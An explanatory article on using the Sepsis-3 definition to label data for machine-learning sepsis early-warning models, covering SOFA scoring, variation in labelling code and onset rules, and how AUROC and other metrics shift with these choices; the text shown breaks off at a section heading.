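# Sepsis-3 as a label for AI early-warning models: what AUROC measures and what it shows about clinical validity

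## What are Sepsis-3 and sepsis early-warning models?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. Almost any infection can lead to it, and it caused an estimated 11 million deaths among about 49 million cases worldwide in 2017. Many hospitals now use software that analyzes patients' electronic records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis. To build such an early-warning model, developers need to sort past patients into those who had sepsis and those who did not, but hospital records don't definitively show who had it. Developers therefore compute an answer for each patient, which machine-learning researchers call a label, often using Sepsis-3, the consensus definition that an international task force published in 2016. The accuracy they report measures how well the model's predictions match these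 labels, and it is not obvious how much that tells a doctor about an individual patient.

### A syndrome without a test

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise low blood pressure. Speed matters because organ damage can build up within hours. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, call sepsis the primary cause of death from infection, "especially if not recognized and treated promptly", but say only that early treatment may improve outcomes. Treating everyone who looks unwell would give antibiotics to patients who don't need them, because fever and a fast pulse are common in people without an infection, and unnecessary antibiotics breed resistance. Giacobbe, Signori and colleagues (2021), in *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning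 Techniques*, add that there is no good evidence on whether doctors can safely wait when they suspect sepsis but see no organ damage yet.

There is no definitive laboratory test for sepsis. The closest is a culture, in which the laboratory tries to grow a microbe from blood or another body fluid. Results usually arrive after treatment has begun, and according to Singer and colleagues, only 30% to 40% of sepsis cases have a positive culture. Routine blood tests can show that organs are failing, but major injury or an inflamed pancreas can produce similar results without any infection. The task force acknowledged that no current clinical measure captures the body's harmful response itself. Asking experts to decide case by case does not solve the problem either, because, as Giacobbe and colleagues note, physicians agree with one another less than one would like.

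### The definition and its criteria

Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". To find such patients in practice, Singer and colleagues gave two criteria, and a patient must meet both:

- Clinicians suspect or have documented an infection. In records, the usual stand-in is that they took a culture and gave antibiotics close together in time.
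- The patient's SOFA score has risen by at least 2 points.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) dates from 1996. It scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 24. The table shows three of the five possible scores for each system.

| Organ system | Measurement | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air (mm Hg) | 400 or more | below 300 | below 100, with breathing support |
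| Blood clotting | Platelets (thousands per µL) | 150 or more | below 100 | below 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | 2.0–5.9 | above 12.0 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, then type and dose of drugs that support it | 70 mm Hg or more | low-dose dopamine, or any dobutamine | high-dose dopamine, epinephrine or norepinephrine |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 15 | 10–12 | below 6 |
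| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | below 1.2 | 2.0–3.4 | above 5.0, or under 200 mL of urine a day |

A patient can easily gain two points, either from a rise in creatinine from 1.0 to 2.1 mg/dL alone or from a mean arterial pressure just under 70 mm Hg (1 point) together with a platelet count of 140 (1 point). The increase in points is measured from the patient's own baseline, but hospitals often have no earlier measurements, so the task force allowed a baseline of zero for anyone not already known to have organ problems. As a result, a patient with unrecorded, long-standing kidney disease will receive points for old damage.

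The criteria also don't establish that the infection provoked a harmful response that damaged the organs, as the definition requires. They establish only that a suspected infection and organ dysfunction occurred around the same time. For example, a patient with a mild chest infection whose blood pressure drops because of a bleeding ulcer can meet both criteria.

The same task force introduced a shorter checklist called qSOFA (quick SOFA), which gives one point each for fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and altered mental state. It needs no blood tests, and two points should prompt staff to look for organ dysfunction. The Sepsis-3 criterion is the rise in SOFA score, but people confuse the two scores. For example, *Sepsis Definitions*, an article on how US rules define the condition, gives two qSOFA points as the criterion.

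### How the task force chose the criteria

The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine and the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine convened the task force of 19 specialists in January 2014. The existing definition of sepsis, from 1991, was based on the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). Patients had SIRS if they had at least two of four signs: abnormal temperature, fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white cell count. They had sepsis if they also had an infection. The task force unanimously found it unhelpful to identify sepsis this way. Many hospital patients meet the SIRS criteria without ever developing an infection, while one in eight intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand who had an infection and new organ failure didn't meet them.

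Choosing a replacement was difficult because, without a reference test, nobody could count how often each candidate got the diagnosis right. *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016) instead evaluated the candidates indirectly, using patient outcomes. Patients with sepsis die, or spend a long time in intensive care, more often than patients with an uncomplicated infection. A good sepsis criterion, applied to patients with suspected infection, should therefore identify those who go on to have these outcomes.

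They started from 1.3 million hospital encounters at 12 hospitals in south-western Pennsylvania between 2010 and 2012 and found 148,907 with suspected infection. About 4% of these ended in death. They developed qSOFA on half of these encounters and used the other half to compare it with SIRS, SOFA and LODS, a more elaborate organ-dysfunction score. The main outcome was death in hospital, and the second was death or an intensive-care stay of three days or more. One of their measures was the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

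| Score | AUROC for death, in intensive care | AUROC for death, elsewhere in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| SIRS | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| qSOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Change in SOFA | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| LODS | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Singer and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.72 for the change in SOFA in intensive care. Seymour and colleagues classed an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 as "adequate". The task force preferred SOFA to LODS because it is simpler and doctors know it better, and kept qSOFA as a prompt outside intensive care.

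The threshold of 2 SOFA points seems to separate patients who died from those who survived less well than the averages suggest. Among intensive care patients with a suspected infection, 98% of those who died had at least 2 points, but so did about 90% of those who survived. The threshold separated patients better on the wards and in the emergency department, where 68% of those who died had at least 2 points and 67% of survivors had fewer.

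All of this is evidence about prognosis. Among people whose doctors already suspected infection, those with more organ dysfunction died more often. That is useful to know, but it does not show that the patients above the threshold had sepsis. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that none of the scores they tested can be used to distinguish chronic from acute organ dysfunction or to attribute the dysfunction to infection.

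The later study *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis* repeated the comparison in another group of critically ill patients and found almost the same AUROC for SOFA among those with infection, 0.75. SOFA predicted death significantly better in patients without infection, as one would expect of a general measure of how ill somebody is. Distinguishing sepsis from other critical illness therefore depends almost entirely on the infection criterion, which in a hospital record consists of orders that clinicians chose to place.

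### Two other definitions, and a new SOFA

Developers also turn definitions other than Sepsis-3 into labels. Two American definitions recur in the literature, and each has its own administrative purpose.

SEP-1 is a quality measure used by Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people. It measures whether hospitals gave patients with severe sepsis or septic shock a bundle of care, such as cultures, antibiotics and fluids, within fixed time limits. Its rules define which patients count and when the time limits start, and researchers have borrowed those rules. SEP-1 keeps the category "severe sepsis", which the 2016 task force dropped as redundant.

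The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) created the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) to count sepsis cases. Public-health officials want to know whether sepsis is becoming more common, and billing codes are a poor guide because hospitals change how they code when awareness or payment changes. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017), a study from a CDC programme, compared clinical data from patient records with insurance claims to see whether the apparent rise in cases and fall in deaths were real. ASE grew out of that work. Its criteria include antibiotic treatment that continues over several days, so it suits counting cases afterwards but can't guide a nurse's immediate decisions.

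Singer and colleagues had asked for an updated SOFA score in future versions of the definition, and one was published in October 2025. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) combined expert voting with data on 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the range from 0 to 24, but changes many of the cut-offs and accounts for treatments that were rare or unknown in 1996. For example, the old circulation score gave 2 points for low-dose dopamine or for dobutamine, and only 0.9% of patients scored 2. SOFA-2 gives 2 points for a low dose of the vasopressors that doctors now use, and 8.9% of patients score 2.

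Overall prediction of death hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.77 for the original. Individual patients' scores changed more. In one US database of 289,000 patients, 49% kept the same total, 40% scored lower and 11% scored higher. Ranzani and colleagues write that their experts treated organ dysfunction as a "scoreable construct defined by operational criteria rather than a precise biological truth".

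The SOFA-2 paper sets no new criteria for sepsis, so the 2016 rule stands, but anyone applying it now has two scores to choose from. Researchers are still studying whether a rise of 2 points means the same thing on the new scale. Ranzani and colleagues validated SOFA-2 only in intensive care, and *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* notes that their cohorts were general intensive-care patients, not sepsis patients in particular. Zhao, Cui and Liu compared the two versions and found that SOFA-2 identified a moderately larger group as septic, with little difference in mortality. They concluded that the threshold of 2 may not need recalibrating. This is compatible with the finding that 40% of patients had lower totals, because the label changes only for patients who cross the threshold, and a patient who drops from 9 points to 6 remains well above it.

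### What an early-warning model takes in and puts out

A sepsis early-warning model uses the data in a patient's record at a given moment. These data nearly always include vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate, and usually include laboratory results and age. Some models also use medications, earlier diagnoses or the text of nurses' notes. The model outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, and recalculates it as new data arrive. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert.

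Developers train the model by supervised learning. They give an algorithm thousands of past patients, each with a label, and the algorithm adjusts its internal weights until high scores tend to go with positive labels. For early warning, they pair the data available at one time with the label some hours later, and the gap is called the prediction horizon. Giacobbe and colleagues tabulated 43 studies, ranging from a model for 121 burn patients to one built on 2.76 million emergency-department visits. Only seven used Sepsis-3 criteria. The others used SIRS, billing codes, physicians' daily judgements or combinations of these, so two models described as predicting sepsis may be predicting different things.

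Early warning is hard because it depends on measurements that haven't been taken yet. In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler wrote Sepsis-3 as an explicit rule that returns "sepsis" if a patient's SOFA score rises by at least 2 from one 24-hour period to the next and clinicians suspected an infection. They then trained language models to follow the rule step by step on intensive-care records. A small model learned to apply it almost perfectly when given the measurements, but every model performed worse when it had to forecast the second day's measurements. Most early-warning models calculate a risk score directly from today's data without an explicit forecast, but their predictions are subject to the same uncertainty about how the patient's organs will function.

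### Four ways to measure performance

Suppose a model has scored seven patients. Three of them later received a sepsis label (the positives) and four did not (the negatives).

- Positives: 0.9, 0.6, 0.4
- Negatives: 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. With so few patients one can check every pair. There are 3 × 4 = 12 of them. The positive at 0.9 beats all four negatives. The positive at 0.6 loses to the 0.7 and beats the other three, and so does the positive at 0.4. That makes 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 wins out of 12, an AUROC of 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

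The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from a graph that gives the same answer. The graph plots sensitivity (the share of positives above the alert threshold) against the false-positive rate (the share of negatives above it) as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. In the example, the curve rises to 1/3, moves right by 1/4 when the threshold passes the negative at 0.7, rises to 1, and then runs level to the right edge. The area under the curve is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1, which is again 10/12.

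Only the order of the scores enters into this. The AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate positives from negatives, and it would be the same if every score were a tenth as large. Three other measures respond to things it ignores:

- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be positives. With the threshold at 0.5, the model alerts on three patients and two are positives, so the PPV is 67%. Researchers also call it precision.
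- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all thresholds. Recall is another word for sensitivity. A common way to estimate the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive: here 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which comes to 0.81.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients whom a well-calibrated model scores at 0.2, about one in five turns out positive. Seven patients are too few to check that properly, but the scores add up to 3.2 expected cases against 3 observed, which is close.

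Real hospitals have far more patients without sepsis than with it. Keep the three positives and put ten negatives at each of the four negative scores instead of one:

| Measure | 3 positives, 4 negatives | 3 positives, 40 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUPRC | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| PPV, with alerts above 0.5 | 67% | 17% |
| Expected and observed cases | 3.2 and 3 | 14.9 and 3 |

The AUROC is unchanged, because each positive still scores higher than the same fraction of negatives. A nurse answering the alerts would notice a large difference, because the share that are false alarms has risen from one in three to five in six. The model also now predicts about five times as many cases as occur. Yet researchers publish the AUROC more often than any other figure. Of the 43 studies that Giacobbe and colleagues tabulated, 38 list an AUROC, five list an area under the precision-recall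 curve, and none lists a measure of calibration.

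## How does the written definition become a label in a patient's record?

Developers turn the Sepsis-3 criteria into labels by writing a program that goes through each patient's timestamps and measurements, but the criteria don't specify many of the program's settings. For example, a patient in intensive care might receive antibiotics 10 hours after admission, have blood drawn for a culture at hour 14, and gain 2 SOFA points at hour 18. The program has to turn these three entries into a yes or no for sepsis and, for early warning, the hour it began.

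### Pairing cultures with antibiotics

The program first looks for a suspected infection. The usual rule, from Seymour and colleagues, requires either a culture within 24 hours after antibiotics or antibiotics within 72 hours after a culture. The time of suspicion is whichever event came first. The patient above qualifies because the culture came four hours after the antibiotics, and the time of suspicion is hour 10, when the antibiotics were given. The culture doesn't have to grow anything, because the rule stands in for what clinicians suspected.

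Not all antibiotics are given for a suspected infection. Surgeons often give a dose before an operation to prevent one. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) therefore required at least two doses within 96 hours. In the Pennsylvania data of Seymour and colleagues, only 76% of encounters with suspected infection met this requirement, so it alone would remove about a quarter of them. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* is stricter, requiring 72 consecutive hours of intravenous antibiotics.

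Studies also differ in which cultures count and how close together the culture and antibiotics must be. Seymour's team accepted cultures of any body fluid, including urine, while Cohen's main analysis used only blood cultures. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), which describes a dataset of trauma patients, allows five days between culture and antibiotics. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* (Desautels, Calvert and colleagues, 2016) cites the Seymour rule but reverses its two time limits, printing 72 hours for a culture after antibiotics and 24 hours for antibiotics after a culture. A patient with a culture at hour 0 and antibiotics at hour 30 would meet the original rule for suspected infection but not the reversed one.

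### Finding the rise in SOFA

Next, the program searches for organ dysfunction around the time of suspicion. Seymour and colleagues searched from 48 hours before it to 24 hours after, because organs can begin to fail before or after clinicians recognise an infection. For the example patient, this window runs from admission to hour 34, so the rise at hour 18 counts and the patient is labelled as having sepsis. Other studies, including *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026), search from 24 hours before to 12 hours after. That window closes at hour 22, so the example patient still qualifies, but would not have if the SOFA score had risen at hour 30.

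A rise also needs a starting point. Suppose another patient with a suspected infection arrives with a SOFA score of 3, improves to 2 by hour 12 and worsens to 4 at hour 18. Three baselines in use give three different answers:

- Desautels and colleagues compare each hour with the score at the start of the window. This patient would have to reach 5 and never does, so the label is "no sepsis".
- *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* looks for an increase of 2 points within a rolling 24-hour window. The score goes from 2 to 4, so the patient meets the criterion at hour 18.
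- *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis* assumes a score of zero before intensive care. On that assumption the patient has already gained 3 points on arrival.

If the baseline SOFA score is taken to be zero, a score of 2 counts as a rise of 2, and nearly every patient in intensive care scores at least that high. Among the 369 infected patients in *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*, 99% had a score of at least 2, but only 77% had a rise of at least 2.

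In *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients*, Verboom, Frencken and colleagues (2019) varied the window and the baseline. They studied 1,582 patients in two Dutch intensive care units whose doctors had started antibiotics for a suspected infection, and calculated what share met the sepsis criteria.

| Rule for organ dysfunction | Infection present at admission | Infection acquired in intensive care |
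|---|---|---|
| SOFA rises by 2, from two days before antibiotics to one day after | 90% | 52% |
| SOFA rises by 2, from the day before antibiotics to the same day | 68% | 22% |
| SOFA is at least 2 at any time in the longer window | 96% | 99% |

The choice matters most for infections acquired in intensive care. These patients had typically been there for six days when the infection began, and most already had failing organs for another reason. A rule that ignores the starting point labels nearly all of them septic.

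Missing measurements are another problem. Four of the six SOFA components rely on blood tests, and doctors don't order every test for every patient. Outside intensive care, Seymour and colleagues found no bilirubin result for 62% of encounters and no value for the lung component for 74%. Developers usually carry the last result forward until the next one arrives, and if there is no result at all, they give the component 0 points, the score for a healthy organ.

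Scoring an untested organ as 0 can make a first test look like a deterioration. If a doctor first orders a bilirubin test at hour 18 and the result is 2.5 mg/dL, the liver score jumps from 0 to 2, and the program records a rise even if the patient's bilirubin has been at that level for years. Desautels and colleagues avoid this jump by copying the first result back to the earlier hours, but that also hides the rise in a patient whose liver failed shortly before the first test.

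### Three answers to when sepsis began

If the only question were whether a patient had sepsis at some point, the program could stop here. An early-warning model also needs an onset time, and Sepsis-3 doesn't define one. The "onset" in the Seymour study is that of the suspected infection, and its purpose was to position the search window. Cohen and colleagues found three readings in the literature, which they call H1, H2 and H3:

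- H1: sepsis begins when the SOFA score has risen by 2 points.
- H2: sepsis begins at the time of suspicion.
- H3: sepsis begins at whichever of these comes first.

For the example patient, onset is at hour 18 under H1 and at hour 10 under H2 and H3. H2 and H3 differ only when the SOFA score rises before the time of suspicion. In a second patient, the SOFA score rises at hour 6, a culture is taken at hour 12, and antibiotics are given at hour 15. The time of suspicion is hour 12, so onset is at hour 12 under H2 and at hour 6 under H1 and H3.

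Cohen and colleagues think H1 makes the most clinical sense, because Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as organ dysfunction. Under H2 or H3, the first patient's sepsis begins eight hours before the SOFA score rises. The program can also assign that onset only in retrospect, because at hour 10 the record contained just one of the three entries it needs.

Published papers use all three readings, sometimes without mentioning the alternatives. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) presents H1 as what Sepsis-3 prescribes. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* uses H2 and, outside intensive care, replaces the SOFA score with qSOFA, the bedside checklist. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity* uses H3. There are other variants. *FedSepsis* places onset in the latest time window in which a patient meets both criteria, and *Rare Event Early Detection* uses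 the time of the culture, which would be hour 14 for the first patient.

The onset time determines which alarms count as correct. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, describes a common way to score a model that makes a prediction every hour. With a prediction horizon of six hours, the six hours before onset are positive and all earlier hours are negative. Predictions from onset onwards don't count. (The PhysioNet Challenge 2019, a public competition in sepsis prediction, also made hours positive from six hours before onset.) Here is how two alarms, at hours 9 and 13, would fare for each of the two patients:

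| Patient and rule | Onset | Positive hours | Alarm at hour 9 | Alarm at hour 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, H1 | 18 | 12–17 | False alarm | Correct, 5 hours early |
| First patient, H2 or H3 | 10 | 4–9 | Correct, 1 hour early | Not counted |
| Second patient, H1 or H3 | 6 | 0–5 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Second patient, H2 | 12 | 6–11 | Correct, 3 hours early | Not counted |

For the first patient, H1 rewards the alarm that is less useful to a doctor. It credits the alarm at hour 13 with five hours' warning, although the patient has been on antibiotics since hour 10. It counts the alarm at hour 9 as a mistake, although only that alarm could have told the doctor something new about the infection. H2 has the opposite weakness, because it counts the second patient's alarm at hour 9 as three hours early when the SOFA score had already been up for three hours. That alarm might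 still be useful, since nobody had yet taken a culture, but it is hard to say that it predicted sepsis.

The onset rule also affects which patients are in the dataset. Researchers often leave out anyone whose sepsis began soon after admission, because the model would have had little data. Cohen and colleagues set this limit at four hours after entry to intensive care. If the second patient's SOFA score had risen at hour 3 instead of hour 6, the limit would have excluded that patient under H1 and H3 but not under H2. In MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, the researchers found between 867 and 2,178 septic admissions, depending on the onset rule and the SOFA window. The AUROC of the models they trained also changed.

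### When the record has no cultures

Some databases, such as BerlinICU, the Charité's collection of 40,132 intensive-care stays, contain no culture results, so developers infer infection from antibiotics alone. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* counts an infection as suspected if a patient received antibiotics at least once every 24 hours for at least three days, and uses the start of treatment as the time of suspicion. It then applies the usual window for a SOFA rise and uses H1 for the onset.

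The three-day minimum excludes most of the Berlin stays in which patients received antibiotics. Patients received them in 55% of all stays, but for three days or more in only 13%, or 5,351 stays. Of those, 4,134 also met the SOFA criterion and got the sepsis label. The same study also used MIMIC-IV (the successor to MIMIC-III), where cultures are available. Only 74% of the MIMIC-IV stays with a sepsis label had three days of antibiotics on record, so the Berlin rule, taken literally, would reject the other 26%.

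*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) explains that the minimum is meant to exclude preventive antibiotics. It exempts patients who died sooner, or who left intensive care sooner but received antibiotics for their whole stay there. The study relied on antibiotics alone for the Swiss HiRID database, which has no culture data, and the American eICU database, where culture data are unreliable. It found far fewer septic patients than an earlier study that also used antibiotics alone and labelled up to 37% of HiRID patients septic.

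Requiring three days of treatment seems a reasonable substitute, since doctors who rule out an infection will usually stop the antibiotics. But the label now depends on decisions doctors made up to three days after the supposed time of suspicion. It can also miscount patients who receive preventive antibiotics for a long time, which Cohen and colleagues say is common with planned surgery.

Incomplete culture data can do more damage than none, because the usual rule still produces a label. The hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III data changed its record system in 2008. Desautels and colleagues found that 3.5% of stays from the old system met their sepsis criteria, compared with 11.3% from the new one. They attribute the gap to missing data in the old system's records, which had fewer details of when staff took cultures and often lacked negative results, so the rule missed many suspected infections.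 They excluded patients recorded in the old system.

### How much published labels vary

In *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) found 22 studies that had appeared by July 2020 and used machine learning to predict the onset of sepsis in adults in intensive care. Nine used Sepsis-3, some with altered time windows. Twelve used versions of Sepsis-2, a 2001 revision of the older definition based on SIRS, and in one study intensive-care doctors labelled the patients themselves. The Sepsis-2 studies also differed in their criteria. Some required five continuous hours of SIRS and a billing code for sepsis, one required SIRS and a culture that grew a microbe, and another required SIRS, one abnormal vital sign and a record that staff had drawn a blood culture.

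The share of septic patients ranged from 3.3% to 63.6% across the studies. Part of this range is artificial, because some researchers removed patients without sepsis until the two groups were the same size, which makes training easier. Entry requirements also varied. Two studies included only patients without cardiovascular disease, and one counted only sepsis that began on the third day or later.

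Even studies that applied the same definition to the same data labeled different patients as septic. The review lists 1,840 septic encounters for Desautels and colleagues and 570 for a 2019 study by Moor's own group. Both studies applied Sepsis-3 to MIMIC-III, included only patients aged 15 or older from the newer record system, and required onset at least seven hours into the stay. Moor and colleagues could not trace such differences to their causes because 19 of the 21 studies with computed labels had not published their labeling code. The Desautels study is among the 19, so readers can't check whether its swapped time limits are a misprint or part of the label. The reviewers decided against pooling the results because the prediction tasks were too different to compare.

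Researchers have since largely settled on Sepsis-3. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a later review that wasn't limited to intensive care, found that 32 of 34 studies used it. The share of septic patients still ranged from 0.15% to 50% across studies.

The next table compares intensive-care datasets and one set of trauma admissions, all with labels based on Sepsis-3.

| Data | Evidence of suspected infection | Share labelled septic |
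|---|---|---|
| A surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim (*Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*) | Culture and antibiotics | 36% (46% if a SOFA score of 2 is enough) |
| Trauma patients (*Rare Event Early Detection*) | Culture within five days of antibiotics | 34% |
| MIMIC-III, newer record system (Desautels and colleagues) | Culture and antibiotics | 11.3% |
| BerlinICU (*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*) | Three days of antibiotics | 10.3% |
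| MIMIC-IV (same study) | Culture and antibiotics | 5.6% |
| MIMIC-III, older record system (Desautels and colleagues) | Culture and antibiotics, with many cultures missing | 3.5% |

Some of these differences are surely real, as patients in a surgical intensive care unit are sicker than most. But the figures can't show that sepsis is six times as common in Mannheim as in Boston, because the studies counted different cases. The Mannheim study included every adult with a complete stay, whereas Desautels and colleagues left out sepsis that began in the first seven hours and the Berlin researchers left out the first four. Such cut-offs can remove a large share of cases, because sepsis tends to appear early. In half of the Pennsylvania encounters with a suspected infection, the time of suspicion came within 4.2 hours of the start.

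Researchers also exclude patients whose sepsis may have begun before they reached intensive care. When Desautels and colleagues excluded everyone who had received antibiotics before then, the share of septic stays fell from 11.3% to 9.7%. Cohen and colleagues applied the same exclusion and also left out the cardiothoracic surgical unit, where many patients would meet the SOFA criterion without having sepsis because they need so much organ support after an operation.

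## How much does AUROC change when only the definition changes?

Two studies have measured how much a model's AUROC changes with the definition used to label sepsis. One trained the same three types of model under each of the Sepsis-3 onset rules, and the AUROC changed by up to 0.06. The other scored a single commercial model against Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and ASE, and the AUROC changed by 0.09. Much of this change comes from which patients each definition includes in the comparison and has little to do with how well sepsis can be predicted.

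### Three onset rules in one database

Sepsis-3 leaves the onset time open, and developers place it at the rise in SOFA score (H1), at the time of suspicion (H2) or at whichever comes first (H3). Cohen and colleagues trained models for all three rules on MIMIC-III. They used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a patient's measurements in order; and a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates how each measurement changes the rate at which an event occurs. Every model received the same 38 variables, plus 75 more computed from them, and estimated each hour whether the patient would develop sepsis within the next six. These are the AUROCs on patients whom the researchers had held back from training:

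| Model | H1 (SOFA rise) | H2 (suspicion) | H3 (whichever is first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| LSTM | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Cox model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

Under any one rule, the best and worst models are 0.03 to 0.05 apart. For any one model, the best and worst rules are 0.04 to 0.06 apart, so the choice of rule matters at least as much as the choice of model. Gradient boosting wins and the Cox model comes last whichever rule applies. Yet the Cox model under H2 scores 0.844, which beats gradient boosting under H3. Someone who met those two figures in separate papers would pick the wrong model. (The test sets were small, with between 140 and 317 septic admissions depending on the labelling choices, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures just overlap.)

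It would be natural to conclude that the time of suspicion is easier to predict than the other onsets. That is only partly true. The study's exclusion of sepsis that began in the first four hours removes the most patients under H3, which uses the earlier of two events. To separate this effect from that of the rule itself, Cohen and colleagues retrained the H1 and H2 models after removing everyone whom H3 would have removed:

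| Model, with H3's exclusions throughout | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.832 | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| LSTM | 0.796 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Cox model | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.780 |

H2's AUROC advantage over H3 shrinks from 0.063 to 0.012 for the LSTM, from 0.064 to 0.015 for the Cox model, and from 0.040 to 0.022 for gradient boosting. The exclusions therefore account for about three-quarters or more of the gap for the LSTM and the Cox model, and a little under half for gradient boosting, the best model. The authors conclude that H3 looks harder to predict mainly because it removes more patients who became septic soon after admission.

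They don't establish why those patients are easier to predict, but there are at least two plausible reasons. First, suppose a patient's SOFA score rises at hour 2 and the first culture comes at hour 10. H3 drops this patient, but H2 keeps them, so the model has to flag someone whose organs have been visibly failing for hours. Second, the model's inputs include time since admission. Sepsis tends to begin early in a stay, so a model can gain some AUROC just by scoring early hours higher, and it gains less once the early cases are dropped.

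An exclusion of this kind can remove most of the cases. *UnfoldML* (2022) describes a system for predicting several stages of illness in turn. In its data from MIMIC-III, 20,009 of the 52,902 adults (38%) met Sepsis-3, but 88% of the onsets fell within six hours of admission to intensive care. After the researchers removed those patients and anyone who stayed less than six hours, 2,370 of the remaining 34,475 patients (about 7%) had sepsis. An AUROC from that group estimates how well a model predicts late-onset sepsis, which is not the typical case in the database.

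In Cohen's study, changing the window in which the SOFA score must rise hardly changed the AUROC, even though it considerably changed the number of patients labelled septic. Accepting cultures of other body fluids as well as blood lowered the AUROC by between 0.01 and 0.04 for every model under every rule. The high AUROCs under H2 do not make it the right rule. Cohen and colleagues state explicitly that their models predict the H2 onset better, which is different from predicting a patient's true condition better.

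### Three official definitions and one model

The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the most widely used sepsis predictor. Version 1 is a regression model with the same coefficients everywhere, while each health system trains version 2 on its own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. The group had trained it on Sepsis-3 labels from about 250,000 encounters in early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Clinicians never saw the scores, so alerts could not prompt cultures or antibiotics that might have changed the labels.

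The researchers then labelled the same 198,494 encounters three times. They counted each encounter once, using its highest score before the onset of sepsis under the definition (time zero). If the patient never met the definition, they used the highest score before discharge.

| Definition | Encounters labelled septic | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
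| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model has its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its highest AUPRC on Sepsis-3. The statement in the paper's abstract that "performance was highest for Sepsis-3" matches the AUPRC ranking. Both rankings are correct, but the AUPRC baseline differs between definitions. Random scores would give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positives, which is 0.012 for SEP-1 and 0.029 for Sepsis-3. The model's AUPRC is about 13 times the random level for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for ASE, which is the same order as for AUROC.

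In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the AUROC is a clear measure of ranking. They reject the view, held by some researchers, that the AUPRC is better for rare conditions because the AUROC makes the model look too good. The AUPRC is lower for rare conditions, they say, because it mixes discrimination with prevalence. They also say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. That seems right, and it means that neither column of the table can show which definition the model serves best.

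### Why a model can do better on a label it never saw

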